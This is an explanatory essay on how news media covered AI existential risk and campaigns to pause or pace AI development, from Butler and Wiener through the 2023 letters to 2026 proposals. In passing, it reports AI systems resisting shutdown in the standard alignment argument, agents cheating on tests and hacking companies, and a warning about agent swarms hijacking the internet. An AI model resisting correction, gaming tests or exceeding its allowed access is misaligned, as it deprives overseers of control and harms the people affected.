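# Media coverage of existential risk from AI and of campaigns to slow its development

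## What are the warnings, and who is campaigning?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about it for decades, mostly among themselves. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, well-known scientists and executives signed two open letters about the danger, and it became a regular subject of front pages and television news. Since then, campaign groups, legislators and AI companies have proposed competing plans to slow or control the technology. Journalists have had to explain both the danger and the plans, usually in a few hundred words.

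This definition differs from the everyday sense of catastrophe. It includes an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their future, and excludes a severe disaster from which societies recover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction) might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such an attack would not meet the definition, though Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing if more powerful systems arrived without safeguards.

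### The argument and the objections to it

The simplest form of the argument starts with superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which several companies say they intend to build. Developers train such a system rather than writing out its goals by hand, adjusting its internal settings until it behaves as they want on the examples they try. Nobody has a reliable way to confirm that it will pursue the same goals in other situations. Making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend is called alignment. Even without malice or consciousness, a system with unintended goals and more ability than its makers would have reason to resist correction or shutdown, because either would keep it from reaching those goals. If it succeeded, people would have lost control, and their survival would depend on whether it left them what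 they need to live.

The speed of AI development makes the worry more pressing for many who hold it. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement if the process becomes self-reinforcing. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, collected comments from signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One signatory, a Google DeepMind safety researcher who goes by Xerxes, observed that developers can test whether a system behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Even people who believe in the risk disagree widely about how likely the worst outcome is. In the same collection, Nate Soares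 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California described experts as split between those who see a 2 to 20 per cent chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance of 90 per cent or more, though this was his own summary and not based on a survey.

Sceptics answer first that the evidence is thin. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024 and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and definitions of AI that rested on consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody can observe from outside. They argued that such scenarios cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. This is a serious criticism of the journal literature, but it applies less to the simple argument above, which does not depend on machines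 being conscious. The review also deliberately excluded blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate has taken place. Its search predates the incidents of 2026, which Amodei and others now offer as evidence.

Another objection, from critics whom Bareis and colleagues cite, is that attention and money spent on a hypothetical loss of control would do more good if spent on existing harms, such as the market power of large technology companies, public dependence on their infrastructure, and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. Campaigners usually reply that the two concerns are compatible. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs among the harms that the institute also wanted governments to address. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether concern for one kind of harm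 draws press and political attention away from the other.

Business leaders and political advisers have objected on different grounds. The reporters Huang and Isaac recounted in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that, after Amodei's essay of September 2026, several of them asked whether he was sensationalising the risk to make life harder for competitors. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Donald Trump, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". A company can profit from a true warning, so the charge is a reason to check Amodei's claims but does not show that he is wrong. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the danger itself, telling CBS News there was "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over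 ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). He may well be right about 2030, but the argument that AI poses an existential risk does not specify a date.

### Four demands that news reports merge

"Slowing AI" covers at least four different demands that campaigners and executives have made, and a person can support one while opposing the rest.

A pause is a halt, for a fixed time or until conditions are met, in training AI systems more capable than today's. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, made the word famous. It called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Companies could have kept selling their existing products, and most research would have continued. The institute suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation used in a training run. It admitted that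 the rules it wanted would take longer than six months to settle, and hoped that competitors would use the time to start coordinating.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. It has gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* lists religious leaders, five Nobel laureates, and public figures from the left and the right among the signatories. Some may have signed for reasons other than fear of extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists economic displacement first among the dangers and extinction last. As worded,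 the ban would apply only to superintelligence, so it is narrower than the pause proposed in 2023. It could also last indefinitely, because the statement doesn't define how broad the scientific consensus or how strong the public support must be.

Pacing is the 2026 term for deliberately slowing frontier AI development by agreement, without a full halt. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time.) The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of doing this. thezvi stressed that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary, and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Amodei called for a slowdown six weeks later. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as an employee, moves on to common standards and speed limits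 among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, takes a similar position. An Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quoted him as expecting rapid progress that is nonetheless "slower than it otherwise could be". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quoted Daniel Eth, a writer on AI safety, who compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to deciding not to bolt a rocket engine onto the back.

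Ordinary regulation sets conditions on how companies build and sell AI but mostly lets them decide how fast to develop it. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests, created an oversight board and made companies liable for certain harms. OpenAI's proposals of September 2026 for a federal law include independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and rules for reporting incidents. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state legislators described AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies as a "warning shot". Regulation can also include pacing. Three of the five principles in Amodei's November outline for legislation (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) are familiar kinds of regulation. The other two are speed limits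 to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

Two days after the employees published their letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that "momentum for an AI pause or pacing mechanism has reached a historic tipping point". (In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by refusing to cooperate, although all would do better if all cooperated.) The employees had asked for the ability to slow development, but the headline and that sentence together suggest that they wanted it to slow down or even pause. Axios described the request more exactly a line later, but many people read only the headline. The Next Web's headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, kept the distinction and was only two words longer. The reported number of signatories also depends on when the article was written,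 since Notebookcheck found 1,293 names on the Thursday of that week and the count was still rising.

Some of the confusion starts with the signatories, whose views differ enough that a reporter's impression of the letter would depend on which of them they interviewed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stated that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause, then went through individual signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, in a comment that thezvi reprinted, said the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

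### Campaigners, companies and critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has existed since 2000, expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is older. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, published the other open letter of 2023, on extinction, and helped to draft SB 1047. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause through lobbying and lawful demonstrations. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban and practises civil disobedience. ControlAI, in London, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence.

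The companies that build AI systems also issue many of the warnings. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that each company had enough reason to make its own models safe. Boston 25 News reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but said on social media that a handful of companies must not control the arrangement.

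Two groups of critics reject the warnings of extinction but want nearly opposite policies. Researchers concerned with present harms, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, tend to favour stricter control of AI companies and of products already on sale. Some of them trace the extinction argument to a family of futurist ideologies. Opponents of regulation, including Sacks, Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen, think new rules would hold back competition and innovation. "Critics say" in a news story can refer to either group, so readers need to know which one is meant.

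### Terms for describing the coverage

The mainstream press writes for the general public, while the trade press writes for people who work in an industry, here mainly technology, business and advertising. Their reports of the July letter reflected different assumptions about what readers cared about. Fortune (2026), a business magazine with a wide readership, discussed the letter alongside government restrictions that had already suspended or delayed new models, and called its language careful and slightly vague. The Decoder, a specialist AI site, explained which security benchmark OpenAI's models had been attempting when they broke into another company, Hugging Face, that month. The two kinds of press overlap because people outside the industry also read technology sites, and news agency stories are republished widely. A local television station in Boston, for example, carried the Associated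 Press story quoted above.

News values are the qualities, such as conflict, novelty and prominent people, that lead editors to choose a story. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". This gave editors a conflict between an insider and his employer over a deadly threat with a date attached. The state legislators' joint statement, issued earlier that month about some of the same dangers, involved no resignation and gave no date. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, and the size of the audience became part of the story.

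Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue to suggest a cause, a judgement or a remedy. It often happens before a journalist is involved. One sentence of the July letter begins "To realize AI's potential". Soares objected that the phrase was "a framing device" that presents AI as a good thing in need of some care, whereas he would compare it to an explosive. thezvi found him too harsh and would have settled for "potential upside". The word "pacing" is also a frame. It allowed people to sign who would have balked at "pause" or "shutdown", and a newspaper that replaces it with either word changes both the framing and the facts.

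Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues the public thinks are important. If months of headlines led readers to rank extinction above job losses among the dangers of AI, that would be agenda-setting, even if they thought extinction no more likely than before. The media may influence politicians' priorities in a similar way. In September 2023, some months after the Center for AI Safety's statement made news around the world, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its warning of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues treat the speech as a sign that the extinction narrative was already shaping policy. News coverage may have brought the issue to her attention, but so may her advisers or the signatories themselves, and we can't tell which from the order of events.

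## How did the press report machine threats to humanity before ChatGPT?

Newspapers were printing warnings about machines overtaking humanity more than 90 years before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". On 13 June 1863 The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer who later became a well-known satirist. Butler congratulated his generation on its mechanical appliances, then treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as early forms of mechanical life. He suggested that machines were evolving too and would eventually enslave people. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler reused the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Darwin took offence.

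The Press was giving space to a clever reader, so its editor did not have to decide whether he was an authority. By 1935, the centenary of his birth, his reputation had grown, and the Evening Post called the satirist a prophet in its headline, *A Prophet Among the Machines*.

### Norbert Wiener and the "thinking machines"

Reporters could quote Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as an expert. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Time's *In Man's Image* reported that Wiener considered these machines the most startling "(and ominous)" development in human evolution. In September 1948, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle had reported on another cyberneticist, Warren McCulloch. The blog Afflictor reproduces the headline in *Warns Machines May Some Day Take Over The World*.

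In August 1950, the same newspaper opened a story about Wiener, which Afflictor also reprints, with the words "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will". The ruin was economic. Wiener expected automatic factories to cause a depression that would make the 1930s look like a "pleasant joke" if the country misused them, but thought they could otherwise give people leisure. He also doubted whether humanity would survive long enough to benefit, but the article does not quote him blaming machines for that.

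Wiener stated the danger more exactly in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a lecture he gave in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May. He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. An IBM checkers program reviewed its past games and adjusted its strategy, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Because a machine also works faster than people can follow, its operators "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner before he noticed. A machine trained on war games with the wrong definition of victory could win on points while losing the country. Both would be failures of alignment that require no malice from the machine.

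The newspapers' versions were shorter. The clippings in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* include the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", which presents a problem of badly specified instructions as one of evil machines, and a 1960 headline reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat to "Man's World". One of those experts, Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and repeated the belief that Wiener had rejected. Readers in 1960 could therefore already find both warnings from scientists and reassurances from a company. It is harder to say how many did, because Freethink took the article from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old technology scares to cast doubt on new ones, and its clippings are not a representative sample.

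In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener that U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964, the reporter raised the catastrophic scenarios and Wiener supplied most of the qualifications. Asked whether "thinking robots" would take over the earth, he called the idea science fiction, unless people became lazy enough to leave every decision to the machine. He said machines would not be able to learn more than people for a long time, if ever. Asked whether they could declare war and doom all mankind, he answered "If we let them", and explained that somebody would first have to build a system that allowed it.

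The magazine also asked whether to halt computer technology before it was too late. Robert Fano, who was running a large computing project at MIT, compared this to stopping a river from reaching the sea, and recommended dams to control the flow. Wiener agreed that people could not unlearn how to build computers, but pointed out that they had held back advances before and did not have to use a new weapon at once. Amodei's 2026 objection that a pause is infeasible resembles Fano's. Fortune also covered the subject that October, in an article it revisited in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024).

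### A search of the British press

The most useful guide to the later British coverage is a blog post, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, by Brigitte Nerlich (2023) of the University of Nottingham. On 8 June 2023 she searched the news database Nexis for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017, and based her history on the roughly 200 from UK newspapers.

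Two hundred articles in under 16 years is about one a month for the whole British press. The rate before ChatGPT was lower, since the total includes the surge of stories in spring 2023.

The earliest of the 200 is an October 2007 Daily Telegraph preview of a BBC television series by the physicist Michio Kaku, headlined "We will have the power of the gods…". It was hardly a warning, and Nerlich classes it as hype. Her account then jumps to 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The centre listed AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology among the greatest threats to humanity. Some tabloids singled out AI, nicknaming the centre "Terminator studies" after the films in which a military computer tries to exterminate people. The Sunday Times took the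 centre more seriously, but the passage that Nerlich quotes from its interview with Rees is about environmental damage, pandemics and failing computer networks, and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

That article shows how such a search can overcount. It can also pick up stories in which AI is an "existential risk" to a company or a trade. A larger problem is that it misses relevant stories. It might not match any of the stories about Wiener described above, because journalists did not yet use the phrase "existential risk" and rarely used "artificial intelligence". Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, looked through New York Times abstracts from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that referred to AI, the first in 1977, against 247 that mentioned robots. A search that starts in 2005 also misses the response to the computer scientist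 Bill Joy's essay of 2000 on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Even in recent years, an article quoting Elon Musk's best-known description of AI, as our "biggest existential threat", would not match unless it also used the word "risk".

Nerlich's figures therefore track one phrase as it entered the news. They are also raw counts, so without the total number of AI articles in each year, they can't show whether existential risk took up a growing share of AI coverage or just grew along with it.

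### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

In 2014 several famous people warned that AI could threaten humanity. The Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted an article in the Independent on 1 May by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument. In October Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

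Journalists were still using these lines in October 2017, when Google's DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself the board game Go. Anjana Ahuja of the Financial Times began with Musk's demon and added, "Boy, can the demon play Go." In 2016, the Guardian quoted Bostrom comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

Two open letters followed in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute published one calling for research to keep AI beneficial. The other, in the summer, warned of a military AI arms race and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Nerlich writes that the year "began" with the weapons letter, but the Sunday Times report she cites is from 2 August. Hawking was one of more than 1,000 people who signed the weapons letter. It was about weapons that armies might soon deploy, not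 the superintelligence he had discussed with the BBC, but his name connected the two subjects. Musk's name also connected them in August 2017, when he and 115 other specialists called for a weapons ban and the Guardian reminded readers that he considered AI humanity's biggest existential threat.

Nerlich names Rees, Bostrom and Musk as the people who appeared repeatedly in these stories. Rees and Bostrom are not scientists who work on AI, and Musk is an entrepreneur. Her search partly explains this pattern. Bostrom had made his name writing about existential risk and Rees had founded a centre with the phrase in its title, so articles containing those words were always likely to quote them. Nerlich did not count speakers either, and her impression is worth checking against a search for "killer robots" or "superintelligence".

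Editors had reasons to prefer Hawking, Musk, Rees and Bostrom to AI researchers. Hawking was the most famous living scientist, and a warning from him was news whatever its subject. Musk spoke in phrases that fitted a headline. Rees and Bostrom had written books on the subject and were available to discuss them. Time had also described Wiener as a rarity among scientists, "willing & able to talk intelligently on almost any subject", and added that many of his colleagues accused him of sensationalism. Most AI researchers worked on narrower problems, such as getting a program to recognise photographs. That work gave them no special standing to predict human extinction, and they may not have wanted to.

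AI researchers also appeared in the coverage. Russell co-wrote the Independent article. In 2009 the New York Times ran a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists at Asilomar in California, who discussed whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Nigel Shadbolt, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Guardian in January 2015 that simple programs could become an existential risk if people used enough of them, much as the Ebola virus does harm without thinking. Nerlich calls him "a lone voice". His scenario has no robots in it, but it is arguably more disturbing because it requires no breakthrough.

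From 2017 the stories became more frequent and more varied. Hawking told readers that the real risk was "competence" rather than malice, which is close to what Wiener had said in 1960. In February 2018 the Independent reported that 26 experts had painted "a terrifying picture of the world in the next 10 years", though their subject was people using AI maliciously. In an April 2020 piece on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, the Guardian said he ranked AI above climate change as a threat to humanity's future, and described him as one of "a tiny number of academics" in his field. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Sunday Telegraph quoted Rees as saying "We're more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence."

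### How gloomy was AI news overall?

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many people in the technology industry privately describe coverage of AI as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Two studies tested that impression against coverage from the years before ChatGPT.

Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, judge whether it was about AI, rate it from pessimistic to optimistic, and mark which of 15 hopes and concerns it mentioned. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to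 one.

Still, the share of AI articles with fears of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. AI coverage was also expanding, so a regular reader would have met the idea more often than that figure suggests. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles in 2010–2015, in the place that "space weapons" had held in the late 1980s.

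The numbers behind this trend are small. The workers found 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, or fewer than eight a year. Because such mentions were so scarce, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if only one of the three workers had chosen it. They checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI:

| Workers who had to agree | Labels that were correct | Correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|
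| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

If the labels for loss of control were about as reliable, roughly one in five of the 231 was mislabeled. A steady error rate would not create a rising trend, but it makes the exact size of the increase uncertain. The category is also broader than extinction. It covers any story in which people lose control of a powerful system, and the workers had a separate label for a "singularity" that harms or replaces humanity.

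Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. They took this as some evidence that the newspaper reflected wider opinion, but it is weak evidence because Reddit users read and share the news. Eric Horvitz also had a part in the events they were measuring, having co-chaired the panel behind the Asilomar meeting.

In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) examined the industry's complaint that negative reporting, especially pictures from the film *The Terminator*, had caused the public's worries about AI. They called this belief "Terminator Syndrome". They used a Google program to score the emotional tone of news data from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that AI coverage was negative.

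This agrees with Fast and Horvitz, but tone is a crude measure of alarm. A calm paragraph about human extinction can score as neutral, and a paragraph can be cheerful about a computer winning at chess without addressing whether readers should worry. Fast and Horvitz had asked people to judge optimism about AI's future because ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture it. An overall result for six decades can also hide a change near the end, and Fast and Horvitz saw the fear of losing control increase in the last few years of their own study.

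## How did extinction become front-page news in 2023, and what followed?

By the spring of 2023, people who built AI had begun to raise the possibility that it might end humanity, so reporters no longer had to ask physicists or philosophers about it. On 29 March, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and editors put "risks to society" in their headlines. Editors switched to "extinction" after the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed a one-sentence statement about it on 30 May.

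### The letter that asked for a pause

The Future of Life Institute gave journalists its letter early under embargo, meaning they agreed not to publish until a set time. Nobody had a scoop, and the main reports appeared on the same day. The letter was dated 22 March, but later accounts differ on whether it was released on 28 or 29 March, probably because of time zones. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, copied the text to a discussion forum at 04:04 on 29 March. If that timestamp is in universal time, it was still the evening of 28 March in California.

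Reuters and The New York Times ran nearly identical headlines, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) and *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I., Citing 'Profound Risks to Society'*. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) also named only Musk. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had also signed the call.

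Musk was the best-known signatory, but an awkward one. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reminded readers that he had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, so a headline about him made it easy to see the letter as a move against a rival. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called that suspicion "quite hilarious" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

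The letter's opening warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Reuters and the New York Times both ended the quotation at "society", cutting the only hint in that phrase that human survival might be at stake. The institute had not stressed survival either. The letter did ask whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, but Akhil (2023) explained the campaign to subscribers of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* by listing other harms, from bias to autonomous weapons, without mentioning extinction. The "key message" was that societies needed time to adapt.

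The headlines also left out what the pause was for. The institute wanted governments to use the time to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, require watermarks on synthetic media, make companies liable for harm, and pay for safety research. It also asked for an auditing system and for institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption. These demands were hard to fit in a headline, and the six-month pause came to stand for the whole letter. Axios misdescribed even the pause, telling readers that the signatories wanted laboratories "to slow down production" when they had asked for a complete halt to one kind of training.

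Reporters had trouble establishing who had signed. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found that the version available before the embargo lifted had Sam Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list. Altman's signature would have meant that the head of OpenAI was asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre of the institute replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, alongside the rapper Ja Rule's. PC Gamer, citing Vice, reported that impostors had also signed as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and as Xi Jinping.

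On Friday 31 March, Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures, while the institute claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter. The gap probably arose because the institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up with checking them, so Reuters counted only the names on display and the institute counted everyone who had filled in the form. Neither figure is a good measure of how many AI experts agreed with the letter.

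### The reply from researchers whose work it cited

The institute supported its claims with 12 pieces of research, and some of the researchers it cited objected. One of the works was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four published a reply through Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations (DAIR, 2023).

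They argued mainly that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software sound like an agent and so draws attention away from the responsibility of the companies that decide to build and sell it. They listed harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, large-scale taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and making builders accountable for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls. They saw the race to build larger models as a choice companies made for profit, and so thought a debate about its speed missed the point.

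DAIR complained of the letter's "positive media coverage", but the critics also got coverage. Reuters ran a full story about them on the day of the reply, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted them at length, with "Fearmongering" in its headline. The conflict made a good story because scientists were attacking a letter that had cited them, and it came two days after the original story, while editors were still interested.

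The coverage conveyed the four researchers' anger better than it explained what they wanted. Reuters reported that Bender had called some of the letter's claims "unhinged" and quoted Mitchell's complaint that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", but it did not mention the rules that the four proposed. The headline's verb, "disown", also implied that the researchers had once belonged to the campaign. Tegmark reasonably replied that citing people for one sentence does not mean they endorse the rest. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that he stood by the letter's contents.

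Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war by influencing how people make decisions, without reaching human-level intelligence. She said other serious risks did not get the same "Hollywood-level attention".

### "Literally everyone on Earth will die"

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter asked for too little. His TIME article came out on the same day as the main news reports, and a Slashdot post preserves its first headline, *'Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down'*. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but had not signed because he believed the letter understated the danger. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite moratorium, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy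 a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce it. Futurism presented the article as a call to end AI "militantly" and described Yudkowsky as a machine learning researcher, while the Slashdot post called him a decision theorist.

On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the subject at a White House press briefing (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as "one thousand of the world's smartest people" wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October, and said a comprehensive process was under way. Doocy then said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

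Jean-Pierre and the room laughed, and she complimented Doocy on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She referred again to the comprehensive process, and he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. She thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter turned to "a little more serious topic" and asked about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

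Doocy's shorter version of Yudkowsky's claim left out an important condition. Yudkowsky had written about "building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything remotely like the current circumstances". Without the first half of that phrase, a viewer could easily think Yudkowsky meant that the chatbots of 2023 would kill everyone. The question about self-awareness was even further from his argument.

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named Yudkowsky and quoted the passage with its condition. Other outlets focused on the laughter. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported it for the Independent two days later. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* treated the exchange as comedy about a "robot apocalypse" and misdated the Thursday briefing to Friday. Jean-Pierre's answer about the Blueprint was the only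 policy information in the exchange, and none of the headlines mentioned it. Still, the joke depended on how extreme the quoted sentence was, so every outlet that told it had to repeat the sentence.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at, because he had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, the method behind modern chatbots. Reporters called him "the godfather of AI". The New York Times broke the news on 1 May that he was leaving Google, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* noted. The Times reporter had interviewed him at home in Toronto the week before. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) came from an interview for the Spectator already scheduled for the day of the announcement, which Lazarus saw ten minutes before they met.

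Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that part of Hinton regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Hinton had believed that neural networks handled language less well than people do, but the larger systems of 2022 led him to think that they might in some respects be better than the brain. He had also stopped answering questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb, on the appeal of a "technically sweet" problem.

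Metz mentioned in two sentences that 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had also warned about AI in April. They included Eric Horvitz, by then chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which was putting OpenAI's technology into its own products. Hinton's resignation made a story with a beginning and an end, which the group's statement did not.

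Metz wrote that Hinton had quit Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that he had joined critics who accused companies of racing toward danger. Readers could infer that he had left in protest at Google. Hinton corrected this on Twitter the same day. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his explanation that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

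As other outlets picked up the story, they also mentioned extinction earlier. Metz ordered the dangers by date, with misinformation already here, a risk to jobs soon, and a risk to humanity "somewhere down the line". He attributed the last of these to the industry's "biggest worriers". In the Spectator, Lazarus told readers in his second sentence that Hinton thought AI could wipe out humanity. Fortune (2023) repeated what Hinton had told MIT Technology Review about machines that would become much more intelligent than people: "How do we survive that?" The later articles did not distort Hinton's views, but someone who read only those articles would have learned less about the nearer dangers he also described.

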